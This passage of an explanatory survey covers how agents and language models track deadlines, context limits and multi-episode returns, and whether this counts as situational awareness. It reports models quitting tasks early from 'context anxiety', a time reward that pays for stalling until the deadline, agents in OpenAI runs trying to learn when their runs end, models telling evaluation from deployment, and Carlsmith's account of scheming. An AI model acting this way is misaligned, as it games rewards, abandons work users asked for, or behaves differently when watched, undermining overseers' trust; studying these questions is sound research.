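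These figures come from one run per task and request, with one wording of the instruction and the highest reasoning setting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko treat control over runtime as a matter of safety as well as convenience, partly because a public investigation had reported agents trying to find out when their runs would end.

### Showing the agent how much time is left

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), agents could not check a clock whenever they liked, as those in AgentTime could. Two copies of the same model played a hiring manager and a job candidate, who had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to bargain over salary, holidays and other terms. Each side had a private table of points, and some trades benefited both. Either side could accept the latest offer or walk away, and if time ran out there was no deal.

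In the control condition, the prompt gave the total time once, at the start. In the time-aware condition, every message also included the number of seconds remaining. To imitate the pace of speech, the program deducted time for each message at a rate of 150 words per minute.

GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 12 of 300 control negotiations (4%) and 97 of 300 with the countdown (32%). Offers were almost equally generous in both conditions, but agents with a countdown accepted 4.5% of the offers they received, compared with 0.6% for control agents. The same model closed at least 98% of its deals when the limit was a number of turns, so the low deal rate was not due to an inability to bargain.

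The control agents could have estimated most of the elapsed time, because their prompt explained the speech rule and they could see the whole conversation. A typical 93-word message used 37 seconds, so a 240-second negotiation had room for about six messages. An agent that counted them would have known that the fifth offer was close to the last. The time the model took to generate its text also counted toward the elapsed time, and the agents could not see that.

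Sehgal and colleagues then tested why the countdown helped. Repeating a line that said the deadline was close, without giving a number, produced more deals than the countdown did. The countdown may therefore work partly by prompting agents to act, in addition to any information it provides. Reminding agents of the total time at every turn raised the deal rate somewhat for two of three models, though never to the level of the countdown, and did not help the third.

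In another follow-up in May 2026, the researchers told agents to work out the elapsed and remaining time for themselves before each action. The table shows the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Model | Total time given once | Agent estimates the time | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7 | 35.7 | 23.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3 | 55.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3 | 14.3 | 35.3 |

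GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better with its own time estimates than with the true time. It could evidently adapt to the deadline, but did so only when the prompt made time part of each decision. GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it had to estimate the time, and this gap was much larger in a rerun without the speech rule.

The countdown clearly helped in five of the ten model configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever reached a deal in either condition, so its results can't be used to judge how it handles time. Absolute deal rates also varied between batches, and the model behind the name GPT-5.1-chat-latest can change, so only comparisons within a batch are reliable.

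### Rewarding the agent for finishing on time

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, trained a model to handle deadlines measured in seconds. The time an agent takes is the sum of its generation time and its tools' running time, so a limit on tokens cannot control it. Ma and colleagues gave the model a tool that reports the elapsed time when called, and used the following reward:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t > T \\ r_f & \text{if } t \le T \text{ and the answer is wrong} \\ r_f + r + \lambda \sin\!\left(\dfrac{\pi}{2}\cdot\dfrac{t}{T}\right) & \text{if } t \le T \text{ and the answer is right} \end{cases}$$

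Here $t$ is the time taken, $T$ the limit, $r_f$ a fixed reward for a correctly formatted answer on time, and $r$ the reward for accuracy. The last term, scaled by the constant $\lambda$, is a bonus for using the available time. It reaches 71% of its maximum at half the limit and 99% at nine-tenths, so small differences in time taken close to the deadline hardly affect the reward.

The bonus rewards idling as much as further reasoning, so a model that has found the right answer halfway to the deadline would gain another $0.29\lambda$ by stalling until time runs out. The sleeping agents in AgentTime behaved as this kind of reward would encourage, but that is not evidence that Astra's training included one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko guess that the ability to follow a requested duration comes from reinforcement learning on such instructions, but their experiments could not test this.

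Ma and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and trained it in two stages. They first fine-tuned it on a large set of worked examples, most of them from a bigger model that had solved problems with a timer. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward above, multiplying the reported generation time by a coefficient to simulate faster or slower hardware. A model that had learned a fixed relation between tokens and seconds would misjudge the deadline under this scaling, so this should train the model to use the reported time.

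The test allowed the model three-quarters of the time it normally needed. On AIME, a set of hard competition problems, the share of answers on time rose from 30% for the original model to 53%. The worked examples had already raised it to 47%, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded only correct answers, then lowered it to 33%. On MATH, an easier set, the share was 56% after the worked examples and the same after training with the time-based reward.

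On hard problems, the trained model's accuracy improved less than its rate of finishing on time. It answered 33% of AIME problems correctly and on time, compared with 27% for the original model. On MATH, that share rose from 42% to 52%. A model that stops sooner on a hard problem often submits a wrong answer earlier. The trained model also wrote more when it had more time, while the original Qwen models wrote about the same amount regardless of the time limit.

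Ma and colleagues found that tool delay changed which model performed best. They ran six sizes of Qwen3 model on text adventure games with a fixed time limit. When the games responded instantly, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 32-billion-parameter model on one game because it generated text faster and so made more moves. When each move took about 50 seconds, all the models made a similar number of moves, and the largest model won on every game. By the same reasoning, an agent should think longer between actions when its actions are slow, which it can do only if it tracks how long they take.

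### Context anxiety

Programmers also noticed that some language models cut their work short, explaining in their reasoning that they were about to run out of room when they had plenty left. This is usually called context anxiety, after the context, the text a model can take into account at one time. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, credit the term to the makers of Devin, a coding agent, who used it to describe Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term refers to what models write and do, and implies nothing about feelings.

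Igbinedion and colleagues studied it with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $n$ discs has $2^n - 1$ moves, so the length of the answer is known in advance and roughly doubles with each added disc. Twelve discs take 4,095 moves. The method is simple, and the main difficulty is writing out every step.

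The researchers gave 270 of these puzzles to six models. A panel of other language models then scored how strongly each reasoning trace expressed, in any wording, the idea that the task was too much for the available space. The researchers used these scores to separate failures in which the model gave up because of length from those in which it tried and got the answer wrong. Giving up because of length accounted for 73% of failures for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 66% for DeepSeek R1, but only 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

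Next, the researchers asked each model how many tokens its solution had required and compared the answer with the number it had actually used. Runs that showed context anxiety overestimated by 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. In a regression controlling for the model and the number of discs, runs with context anxiety were 15.3 percentage points less accurate. When they succeeded, their answers were 54% longer, or about 2,300 tokens.

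Igbinedion and colleagues conclude that models give up because they overestimate how many tokens a task needs. But they asked for the estimate after the model had finished, so it does not show what the model's estimate was when it gave up. The question is also ambiguous for an abandoned puzzle. If a model quits after 3,000 tokens and estimates that a full solution requires 40,000, the estimate may be right, but this method counts it as a gross overestimate. Asking the model for a forecast before it starts, as AgentTime does with minutes, would avoid both problems.

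Among incorrect answers, the anxious runs used more tokens than the others, which also fits poorly with the explanation that those models stopped before making a real attempt. The regression cannot show the direction of causation, since a model may mention the limit because it is already struggling with the puzzle.

Some of the fears about the output limit may also have been justified. The paper puts the maximum output of current models at roughly 60,000 to 128,000 tokens and says that every puzzle fits well within it. At ten tokens per move, the largest puzzle takes about 41,000 tokens. At twenty, it takes about 82,000, which is more than some models could produce. The limit is clearly irrelevant for eight-disc puzzles, which take 255 moves.

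### Training the anxiety away

To see whether this behaviour could change, Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on correct solutions that showed no sign of context anxiety. They trained on puzzles with even numbers of discs and tested on odd ones. Context anxiety fell from 28% to 12% with five discs and from 63% to 34% with seven.

The gains in accuracy were smaller. With five discs, accuracy rose from 76.7% to 83.3%. With seven discs, it rose from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle out of 30 to two. A model fine-tuned on all correct solutions, including the anxious ones, did much worse with five discs, at 46.7%. This comparison is the best evidence that the filtering mattered.

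Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy on a different task, finding the shortest path through a small grid, from 3.3% to 30%. But here the model trained on all correct solutions reached 23.3%, so most of the gain came from practice on correct reasoning in general. The low accuracy with seven discs suggests that the model's main difficulty was the puzzle itself. After fine-tuning, it often wrote very long attempts that were still wrong.

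### Summarising too soon

When the context fills up, many harnesses use compaction to continue the run, replacing the older part of the transcript with a short summary. Compaction can lose details, which is a reason to delay it. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026) let models decide when to compact, and compared this with a harness that compacted automatically at 80% of the budget. The tasks were document research and machine-learning projects, with budgets from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

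At first, the instructions told the models to consider compaction only after using 85% of the budget, and most waited until about then. Without that instruction, several models began much earlier. With a budget of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3's median first compaction moved from 84% to 29% of the budget, and Claude Opus 5.5 started compacting at 16%, or about 20,000 tokens. With a budget of 256,000 tokens, DeepSeek V4 Pro moved from 83% to 40%. GPT-6.1 Sol changed less.

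With budgets of 128,000 tokens or more, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction to wait than with the automatic method. GPT and Opus showed no comparable loss. It is uncertain how much starting early lowers scores, because the benchmarks have only 90 and 22 tasks and the comparison is with the automatic method rather than with the same model told to wait. Smaller contexts can also help. With a budget of 32,000 tokens, Kimi read 41% fewer tokens in total when it managed its own context, and scored slightly higher.

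Devoto and colleagues also call this context anxiety, but they recorded when the models acted, whereas Igbinedion and colleagues recorded what the models wrote about the limit. Devoto and colleagues' models also had a live indicator of how full the context was, so they didn't have to guess. Devoto and colleagues suggest that a model that compacts at 29% may have learned to keep its context short to save tokens, and they note that Kimi K3's training penalized overly long runs. If so, early compaction would be a side effect of a length penalty like DAPO's, carried over to a situation where length has little downside.

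Opus behaved differently when space really was short. With a budget of 64,000 tokens, it usually gave its final answer at the first warning that the context was nearly full, as though the run had to end there. It could have compacted the transcript and continued.

### A clock in words

The simulator gives the hopper with a clock the correct remaining time as a number in every observation, and each new number replaces the last. A language model usually gets the time as a line of text. It may have to call a tool to get that line, the call takes time, and the line stays in the transcript after it is out of date.

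Fable is an extreme example. On two hard questions in AgentTime, it reasoned first and started counting time only when it first checked the clock. In one of these runs, the prompt included a request for 75 seconds from the start, but Fable reasoned for ten minutes before checking the clock to pace itself, and answered after fifteen minutes. A hopper that receives the time at every step cannot start counting late in this way.

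Researchers can also give a language model the time as a number, as they do for a robot. *ChronoState* (Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues, 2026) left the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, unchanged and added modules that feed the elapsed seconds directly into its internal activity. The prompt described a situation, such as a stored file that expires after a certain time, and the model had to choose whether to use the file or fetch a new copy. The correct choice depended on both the prompt and the number of seconds supplied by the modules.

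The model chose correctly in 93% of cases. Its accuracy fell to 55% without the time, and to 33% when the researchers swapped in times from other examples, because it followed the time it was given even when that time was wrong. A version that was also fine-tuned, but read an ordinary timestamp in its prompt, reached 99%. Siavoshian and colleagues therefore do not claim that a hidden number is the better method. They argue that text is easier to interfere with, since a timestamp in a prompt can be missing or contradict something a user has written.

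A false limit can also mislead a robot if the limit changes after training. A language model could learn a limit in training, through penalties on long responses, read one in the prompt, or repeat what people have written about older models with lower token limits. A wrong number in the prompt is quick to correct, while a habit from training may take more training to change.

An experiment could separate the influence of the prompt from that of training by varying the stated limit and the real one independently. Suppose a model can use 128,000 tokens, and the prompt gives the limit as 128,000 in some runs, 32,000 in others and not at all in the rest. If the model starts to wrap up at a fixed share of the stated limit, it is relying on the prompt. If it starts at about 30,000 tokens in every run, the limit probably comes from training. Devoto and colleagues varied the real and stated budgets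 together, so their results cannot separate the two influences, although the effect of a single sentence about 85% shows that the prompt influences the model considerably.

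## Agents whose learning or memory spans several episodes

Most of the agents described so far treat each episode as separate. A hopper trained with a 300-step limit gets no credit in one episode for anything that helps it in the next, and a reset clears any memory it has. But if the same task repeats, an agent can gain by using an early episode to gather information for later ones. Some researchers have deliberately trained agents to do this. One experiment also unintentionally produced similar behaviour in agents whose learning algorithm counted only the immediate reward.

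### Carrying memory across a reset

Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained agents on what they call trials. A trial is a series of episodes on one fixed task, such as several runs through the same maze, and each new trial brings a new task. Their method differs from ordinary training in three ways:

- The agent has a recurrent network whose internal activity carries over from one episode to the next. The program clears it only between trials.
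- At every step, the agent receives its last action, its last reward and a flag that is 1 if the episode has just ended.
- Training maximises the discounted reward over the whole trial.

The flag lets the network distinguish a reset from an ordinary step. The network could also use it to count resets, much as recurrent networks can count steps within an episode.

The name RL² refers to two layers of learning. An ordinary, slow algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many trials, updating them only once every several episodes on a task, according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Any improvement between the first and second runs through a maze therefore comes from the network's internal activity, which works as a second, fast learning algorithm. Researchers call this approach meta-reinforcement learning.

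Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) independently developed the same idea in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, but they used the terms the other way round, with "episode" for the whole series and "trial" for a single attempt. Here, "trial" always means the whole series.

The longer return also changes the update at the end of an episode. If the trial continues, the target is

$$y = r + \gamma\, v(s_0', h')$$

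where $s_0'$ is the first state of the next episode and $h'$ is the memory the agent takes into it. In ordinary training, bootstrapping from the start of the next episode is a bug that automatic resets can cause. Here it is correct, because the rewards of the next episode are part of the return. Only the end of the last episode has the target $r$ alone.

### Paying in one episode to gain in the next

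Duan and colleagues' maze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the target and −0.04 for each step. Suppose the agent already knows a 20-step route, which is worth $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and passes an unexplored opening. With probability 0.2, the opening leads to the target in 5 steps, which is worth 0.8. Otherwise it is a dead end that adds 5 steps, which reduces the episode's reward to 0. The table gives the average undiscounted reward for a trial of two episodes.

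| | Try the opening first | Keep to the known route |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Second episode | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| Whole trial | 0.48 | 0.40 |

Trying the opening loses 0.04 on average in the first episode. In the second, the agent gains 0.12 by taking the shortcut if there is one and the known route if there isn't. An agent trained on single-episode returns would never try the opening, even with a perfect memory. An agent that forgot what it had found would get at most 0.36 afterward, so it should not try the opening either.

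The best choice also depends on how many episodes are left. With one left, the opening is worth trying only if the chance of a shortcut is above 25%. The threshold falls to 14% with two left and 10% with three left. An agent that tracks its position within the trial can apply the right threshold.

### What the first agents learned

Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on trials of two episodes and tested it on 1,000 mazes it had not seen. On small mazes, its successful runs took 52.4 steps on average in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The second run was no longer than the first in 91.7% of mazes. The agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again.

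When the researchers extended the trial to five episodes, the later episodes took 43 to 44 steps. The agent was evidently still using what it remembered, but the result does not show that it tracked how many episodes were left, because heading straight for a remembered target is the best policy however many remain.

A second experiment, on small random problems with ten states and five actions, is more relevant to trial length. In trials of ten episodes, RL² collected a total reward of 156.2, compared with 150.2 for the best hand-designed algorithm. In trials of 100 episodes it collected less than the best hand-designed algorithm, 1,913.7 compared with 1,973.9. Duan and colleagues suggest that the agent did well in short trials because it stopped exploring sooner, since ten episodes are too few to learn how such a problem works. They inferred this from the scores and did not measure when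 the agent stopped exploring.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an agent would give up immediate reward for information. Their agent had five pulls on eleven slot machines, and each pull is like a one-step episode. Nine machines paid 1 and one paid 5. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which machine paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh machine paid 0.55 on average, while any other machine paid 1.4 on average.

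The trained agent pulled the informative machine first and then the best one four times, which gives an average total of 20.55. An agent that searched among the other ten machines until it found the best one would average 11. With only one pull left, the informative machine would be the wrong choice. The agent's input included the number of the current pull, but every series had five pulls, so the result does not show whether the agent would have behaved differently in a shorter series.

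### DeepMind's adaptive agent

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) applied the method on a much larger scale in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. Their agent, AdA, acts in a simulated three-dimensional world where the goal and the rules for combining objects change from task to task, and some of the rules are hidden. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. In training, the agent had one to six attempts at each task and kept its memory between them. Its input included information about the current attempt and the time.

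In one task, combining the wrong pair of objects makes the goal impossible to reach. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations and sometimes made this mistake. With more attempts, it repeated the combination that had worked and collected the objects more efficiently. Extra attempts raised the score on the last attempt in over 80% of 1,000 test tasks. Scores kept rising at 8 and 13 attempts, more than the agent had in training.

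AdA may have done better on its last attempt only because it had more experience of the task by then. Its scores with a single attempt are better evidence of whether it used the number of attempts left. They matched those of an agent trained only on single attempts, whereas an agent that always devoted its first attempt to exploration would probably have scored lower. AdA may therefore have explored less when it had only one attempt. Alternatively, exploring well and scoring well on a first attempt may require much the same behaviour in these tasks.

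### Language models with several attempts

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a language model, Qwen3-4B, on trials of up to three attempts. A trial ends as soon as the model succeeds. The model's only memory between attempts is text. After a failed attempt, it writes a note about what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt. The next prompt includes this note and a record of the earlier moves.

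The return for an action at step $t$ of attempt $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)}$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the attempt, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the return of a later attempt from its start, and $N$ is the number of attempts. The researchers usually set the second discount factor, $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$, to 0.6. A success on the next attempt then gives every action in the current one a credit of up to 0.6, including the writing of the note.

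The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts, alongside results for the best model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle, and Webshop is a simulated online shop where the model has to find a particular product.

| Task and training | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, single episodes | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
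| Sokoban, whole trials | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper, single episodes | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper, whole trials | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop, single episodes | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop, whole trials | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

As in the maze example, the model trained on whole trials did worse than the other model on its first attempt in MineSweeper and Webshop, and much better by its third. If the only reward is 1 for a success, the MineSweeper figures give a discounted return of 0.60 per trial for this model and 0.54 for the other. With $\gamma_{\text{traj}} = 0$, the returns would be 0.44 and 0.52, so training would favour the model that does better on its first attempt.

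Jiang and colleagues also varied $\gamma_{\text{traj}}$ and found that 0.6 worked best in Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 in MineSweeper. Each new attempt at MineSweeper uses the same board, so a lost game shows where at least one mine is. This may be why giving later attempts more weight helps there.

The published prompts contain no count of the attempts left. The model can tell its first attempt from a later one because the first prompt has no notes, but it can only have learned the limit of three from training. A user who wanted a single attempt would therefore get a model that plays as if it had two more. AdA trained with a varying number of attempts and showed no such loss with only one. The tasks are too different for a firm comparison, but the contrast fits the general rule that an agent needs to observe the remaining time when the limit varies.

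*MAGE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for both single-player tasks and games against other agents, using only the reward from the final attempt. Poor results in earlier attempts therefore carry no penalty. In the maze example, the agent should try the opening however small the chance of a shortcut, because the 0.04 it loses in the first episode no longer counts. This objective suits tasks where only the last attempt matters, but it gives the model no incentive to do well in earlier attempts except to learn something.

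### An outer loop that rewards what the agent ignores

All of these designers wanted their agents to look beyond a single episode. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the opposite case, in which the designer wants the agent to ignore later consequences. A news recommender, for example, can improve its accuracy by predicting users' clicks better, but also by changing users' interests or driving away those who are hard to predict. A designer might hope to rule out such influence on users with a short-sighted algorithm that learns only from the accuracy of the current prediction. The paper describes the incentive to change the users as still present but hidden from the learner.

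To test this, they used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The table gives the reward at each step.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected on the last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated on the last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always reduces the current reward by 0.5 and adds 1 to the reward on the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. The researchers set $\gamma = 0$, so the learning algorithm treated every step as a separate episode, although each action still affected the reward on the next step. Defecting is the intended behaviour in this test, because cooperating represents changing the environment to increase later reward. The agent observed nothing and had no memory, and its policy was a single number that set the probability of defecting.

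With an ordinary learning algorithm, the agents learned to defect, and the hidden incentive almost never affected them. The researchers then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning that runs many learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. At regular intervals, it ranked the learners by their reward on the interval's last step, replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusted settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, many agents then learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short, even though the reward for each step and the value of $\gamma$ had not changed.

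The inner algorithm reinforces only actions that bring immediate reward, which pushes every learner towards defection. The outer loop compares whole learners and copies those that earn more reward. Learners that have been cooperating for a while earn more than those that have been defecting, so the habit of cooperating spreads, although no individual learner gets credit for the later benefit.

This explanation is incomplete, because cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues suspected that two separate mechanisms were at work, and tested each one with an algorithm that had only that mechanism:

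- To test the longer timescale, they used an outer loop that maximised the total reward over an interval. It produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step.
- To test the link between an agent's present action and its previous one, they used Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ and no outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent cooperated most of the time.

The Q-learning result comes from state aliasing. An agent that seldom changes its behaviour usually repeats its previous action, so its records pair defection mostly with −0.5 and cooperation mostly with 0, although defecting is better by 0.5 whatever it did on the previous step. The effect required a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. Without such a start, the agent always learned to defect.

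Context swapping, a remedy tested in the same study, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its cooperation. In most cases this reduced cooperation to nearly the level without meta-learning, though it still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step.

In a simulated news service, population-based training improved accuracy faster but also caused larger changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Context swapping did not help. The researchers built the simulation so that recommendations would change users. The result therefore shows that meta-learning can increase such changes, but not how large they are in real services.

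### Two meanings of "episode"

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later, Carlsmith (2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivized episode. The intuitive episode is what a designer would naturally call an episode, such as one run through a maze. The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actively pushes the agent to optimise. The table applies this distinction to each of the examples above.

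| Training | Intuitive episode | Span that training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, time limit treated as a termination | 300 steps | Up to the limit |
| Hopper, bootstrapping at the limit | 300 steps | A predicted run with no limit |
| RL² in a maze | One run | Every run in the trial |
| Language model in *MAGE* | One attempt | All attempts, judged by the last |
| Short-sighted learner | One step | One step |
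| Short-sighted learner with an outer loop | One step | Longer than one step |

The rewarded span can also be shorter than what we would intuitively call an episode. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent in the middle of a 1,000-step episode has almost no incentive to prepare for its end, because rewards that far away are so heavily discounted. In other cases the span is longer. In DReST, a scheme for training agents to be neutral about shutdown, the reward for each run depends on the lengths the agent chose in earlier runs, so the rewarded span is the whole series of runs, even though the agent doesn't remember the earlier ones.

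The distinction matters to Carlsmith because he is concerned with beyond-episode goals, which extend past the incentivized episode. An agent with such a goal might seek reward in training only as a means to achieving that goal later. An RL² agent that gives up 0.04 in its first run through a maze to gain 0.12 in its second does not have a beyond-episode goal by this definition, because training rewarded that exchange. A researcher who treated a single run as the episode could easily conclude that it does.

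It can be hard to work out the incentivized episode from the training code, as the population-based experiment shows. An alternative is to give an agent an action that lowers its reward in one episode and raises it in a later one, and see whether the agent takes it. Neither result is conclusive. An agent may take the action even though nothing in its training rewarded a longer span, as the Q-learning agents did when they cooperated. An agent that doesn't take it may only lack the capacity or the practice to learn it, which is why Krueger and colleagues made their test so simple that a policy with one adjustable number could pass or fail it.

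## Whether tracking an episode counts as locating oneself in training

A simulated hopper that throws itself forward just before a 300-step limit is responding to a setting in the training program, because nothing in the simulated physics changes at step 300. One could conclude that the hopper has learned something about its own training, and that it differs only in degree from a language model that works out that somebody is testing it, an ability researchers call situational awareness.

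### What situational awareness means

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, take the term "situational awareness" from Cotra and use it for a system's skill at identifying which of its general knowledge applies to itself and its present circumstances, and using that knowledge to choose actions. For example, the system might use the fact that its supervisors are looking for a certain behaviour, or that people probably trained it with a certain algorithm. Ngo and colleagues regard the skill as a spectrum that behavioural tests can measure, and warn against confusing it with awareness as discussed in philosophy or psychology.

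Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, give a stricter definition with three conditions:

- The model knows in technical detail how people develop models like it, including training, testing and deployment (release for real use).
- It can recognise which of these stages it is in, provided that the stages differ enough to tell apart.
- This knowledge is self-locating, which means that the model knows the facts are about itself.

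They explain the last condition with an example in which the actor Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He now knows the fact, but he won't look for the medication until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

In an appendix, Berglund and colleagues restate the conditions as behaviour. A model knows a proposition if it answers "Yes" however it is asked whether the proposition is true. It has self-locating knowledge if it produces an output whenever its knowledge implies that this output is best for it. They don't claim that this is an especially good formalisation. A hopper would fail the test because it can't answer questions, so simpler agents need a test that doesn't use language.

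Laine and colleagues turned a similar idea into the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the dataset covers a model's knowledge of itself, its recognition of contexts such as testing and deployment, and its ability to act on both. One item tells the model to answer in one language if it is an AI and in another if it isn't. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) reports that the dataset has over 13,000 questions in seven categories. The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) uses the term "contextual self-localization" for one part of situational awareness, the ability to tell training, evaluation and deployment apart.

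### Five facts that an agent might represent

An agent that keeps track of its episode might represent several facts. The earlier test for awareness of the time left works for each of them. The test is to change only that fact and check whether the agent's actions or value estimates change appropriately. The table lists a test for each fact and which of the agents described so far probably pass it.

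| Fact | What a researcher would change | Agents that probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| The current step | The elapsed time | Grid-world agents with a recurrent memory; robots that imitate steady demonstrations |
| The steps left | The countdown | The hopper and the car driver with a clock; some language models with a countdown |
| The world resets | Whether another run of the same task follows | DeepMind's AdA, perhaps |
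| Reward counts over a certain span | The point at which reward stops counting, while the run goes on | None clearly |
| The agent is in training and not in use | Whether the run is a training run, with the same limit | Some language models, though the evidence is disputed |

An agent does not have to learn these facts in a fixed order. For example, a language model can learn from textbooks that training runs restart, yet lose track of how long it has been working.

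An agent does not need to represent a fact that never varies. Learning can build resets and the span over which reward counts into the policy, just as it can build in a fixed time limit, without giving the agent any way to notice if the resets or the span changed.

### Where the earlier agents stand

The hopper trained with bootstrapping at its time limit passes none of these tests, because its training gives it no reason to treat step 299 differently from step 1. The agents that reproduced the gap between two flashes are a borderline case, because they measured time from a flash rather than from a reset.

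The best evidence that agents track the current step comes from the grid-world agent whose score fell when researchers erased its memory and mostly recovered when they gave it a clock. The best evidence that they track the steps left comes from agents whose risk-taking depends on the time remaining, such as the driving agent that overtakes only when time is short. Language models differ widely. GPT-6 Astra mostly worked for as long as a user asked, while Fable 5.1 mostly did not. A model with context anxiety seems to represent how much space is left in its context window, but gets the amount wrong.

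The RL² maze agent used its memory of the first run in its second, which required treating the maze as unchanged even though its own position had jumped back to the start. This is good evidence that the agent handles resets, but not that it expects them, since it could respond to each one only after it happens. AdA is a better candidate for expecting resets, because its score when given a single attempt suggests that it may have explored less when no further attempt would follow.

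*Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) proposes that a model without episodic memory, or memory of particular past events, can have only a very limited form of situational awareness. This seems right for a simple robot. If each reset clears its memory, it never experiences a reset, and each run is like its first. But a language model without episodic memory could still know about resets from its training text.

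No agent so far clearly represents the span over which its reward counts, which Carlsmith calls the incentivized episode. The agents' behavior fits that span, but in nearly every experiment the reward stops counting when the run or series of runs ends, so they may be tracking that ending instead. A researcher would have to separate the two, for example by letting some runs continue for 100 steps after the last step that earns reward and marking those runs in a way the agent can observe.

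### The evidence on training and use

The only evidence about the last fact in the table comes from language models. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites an experiment by Needham and colleagues in which models distinguished evaluation from deployment significantly better than chance, even without explicit markers.

The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. A model might recognise a public benchmark because it memorised the questions, or describe its own habits with a stock response, and neither would require self-knowledge. Scores on the Situational Awareness Dataset also rise moderately with scores on a general knowledge exam, so the dataset may partly measure general ability.

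Failures are hard to interpret too. The same review gives some weight to a study by Phuong and colleagues in which models failed tests of situational awareness. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) treats failures on Google DeepMind's tests as only weak evidence that a model lacks basic situational awareness. A model could fail because it gives up too soon or uses tools badly, and the tests miss awareness that builds up through memory or over several sessions.

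Some tests also don't require self-knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (2026) adapts a task from Laine and colleagues' dataset in which a model must judge from cues in a text whether it is in training, evaluation or deployment. A person could make much the same judgement about a stranger's transcript. A correct answer shows that the model can recognise the stages, but not that it would apply the answer to its own behaviour.

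In September 2026, collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reported that agents from OpenAI's internal runs had tried to find out when those runs would end. OpenAI acknowledged the agents as its own, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). It is unclear whether the runs were for training or testing.

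An agent can look for the end of its run simply because it is working to a deadline. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do connect time tracking to situational awareness. They note that the Situational Awareness Dataset tests what models know about their identity and circumstances, and that for an agent in the middle of a task, this raises the question of how much time it has left. But their experiments measured how well agents judged and controlled time, not whether the agents knew they were in a test.

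The five-level scale in *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) shows how far tracking an episode is from locating oneself in training. The levels are recognising oneself as an AI, telling contexts such as evaluation and deployment apart, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. Counting steps is not one of them, and a hopper that tracked time perfectly would not reach even the first level.

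### The case for continuity

The argument that the hopper differs only in degree from a situationally aware model has four steps:

1. Gravity, the ground and the hopper's joints are the same at step 301 as at step 299. The limit comes from the program that runs the training.
2. With a clock, the hopper takes different actions in the same posture depending on how close the limit is.
3. Its policy therefore depends on a fact about its training.
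4. Situational awareness is a spectrum, and depending on one fact about training is a small amount of it.

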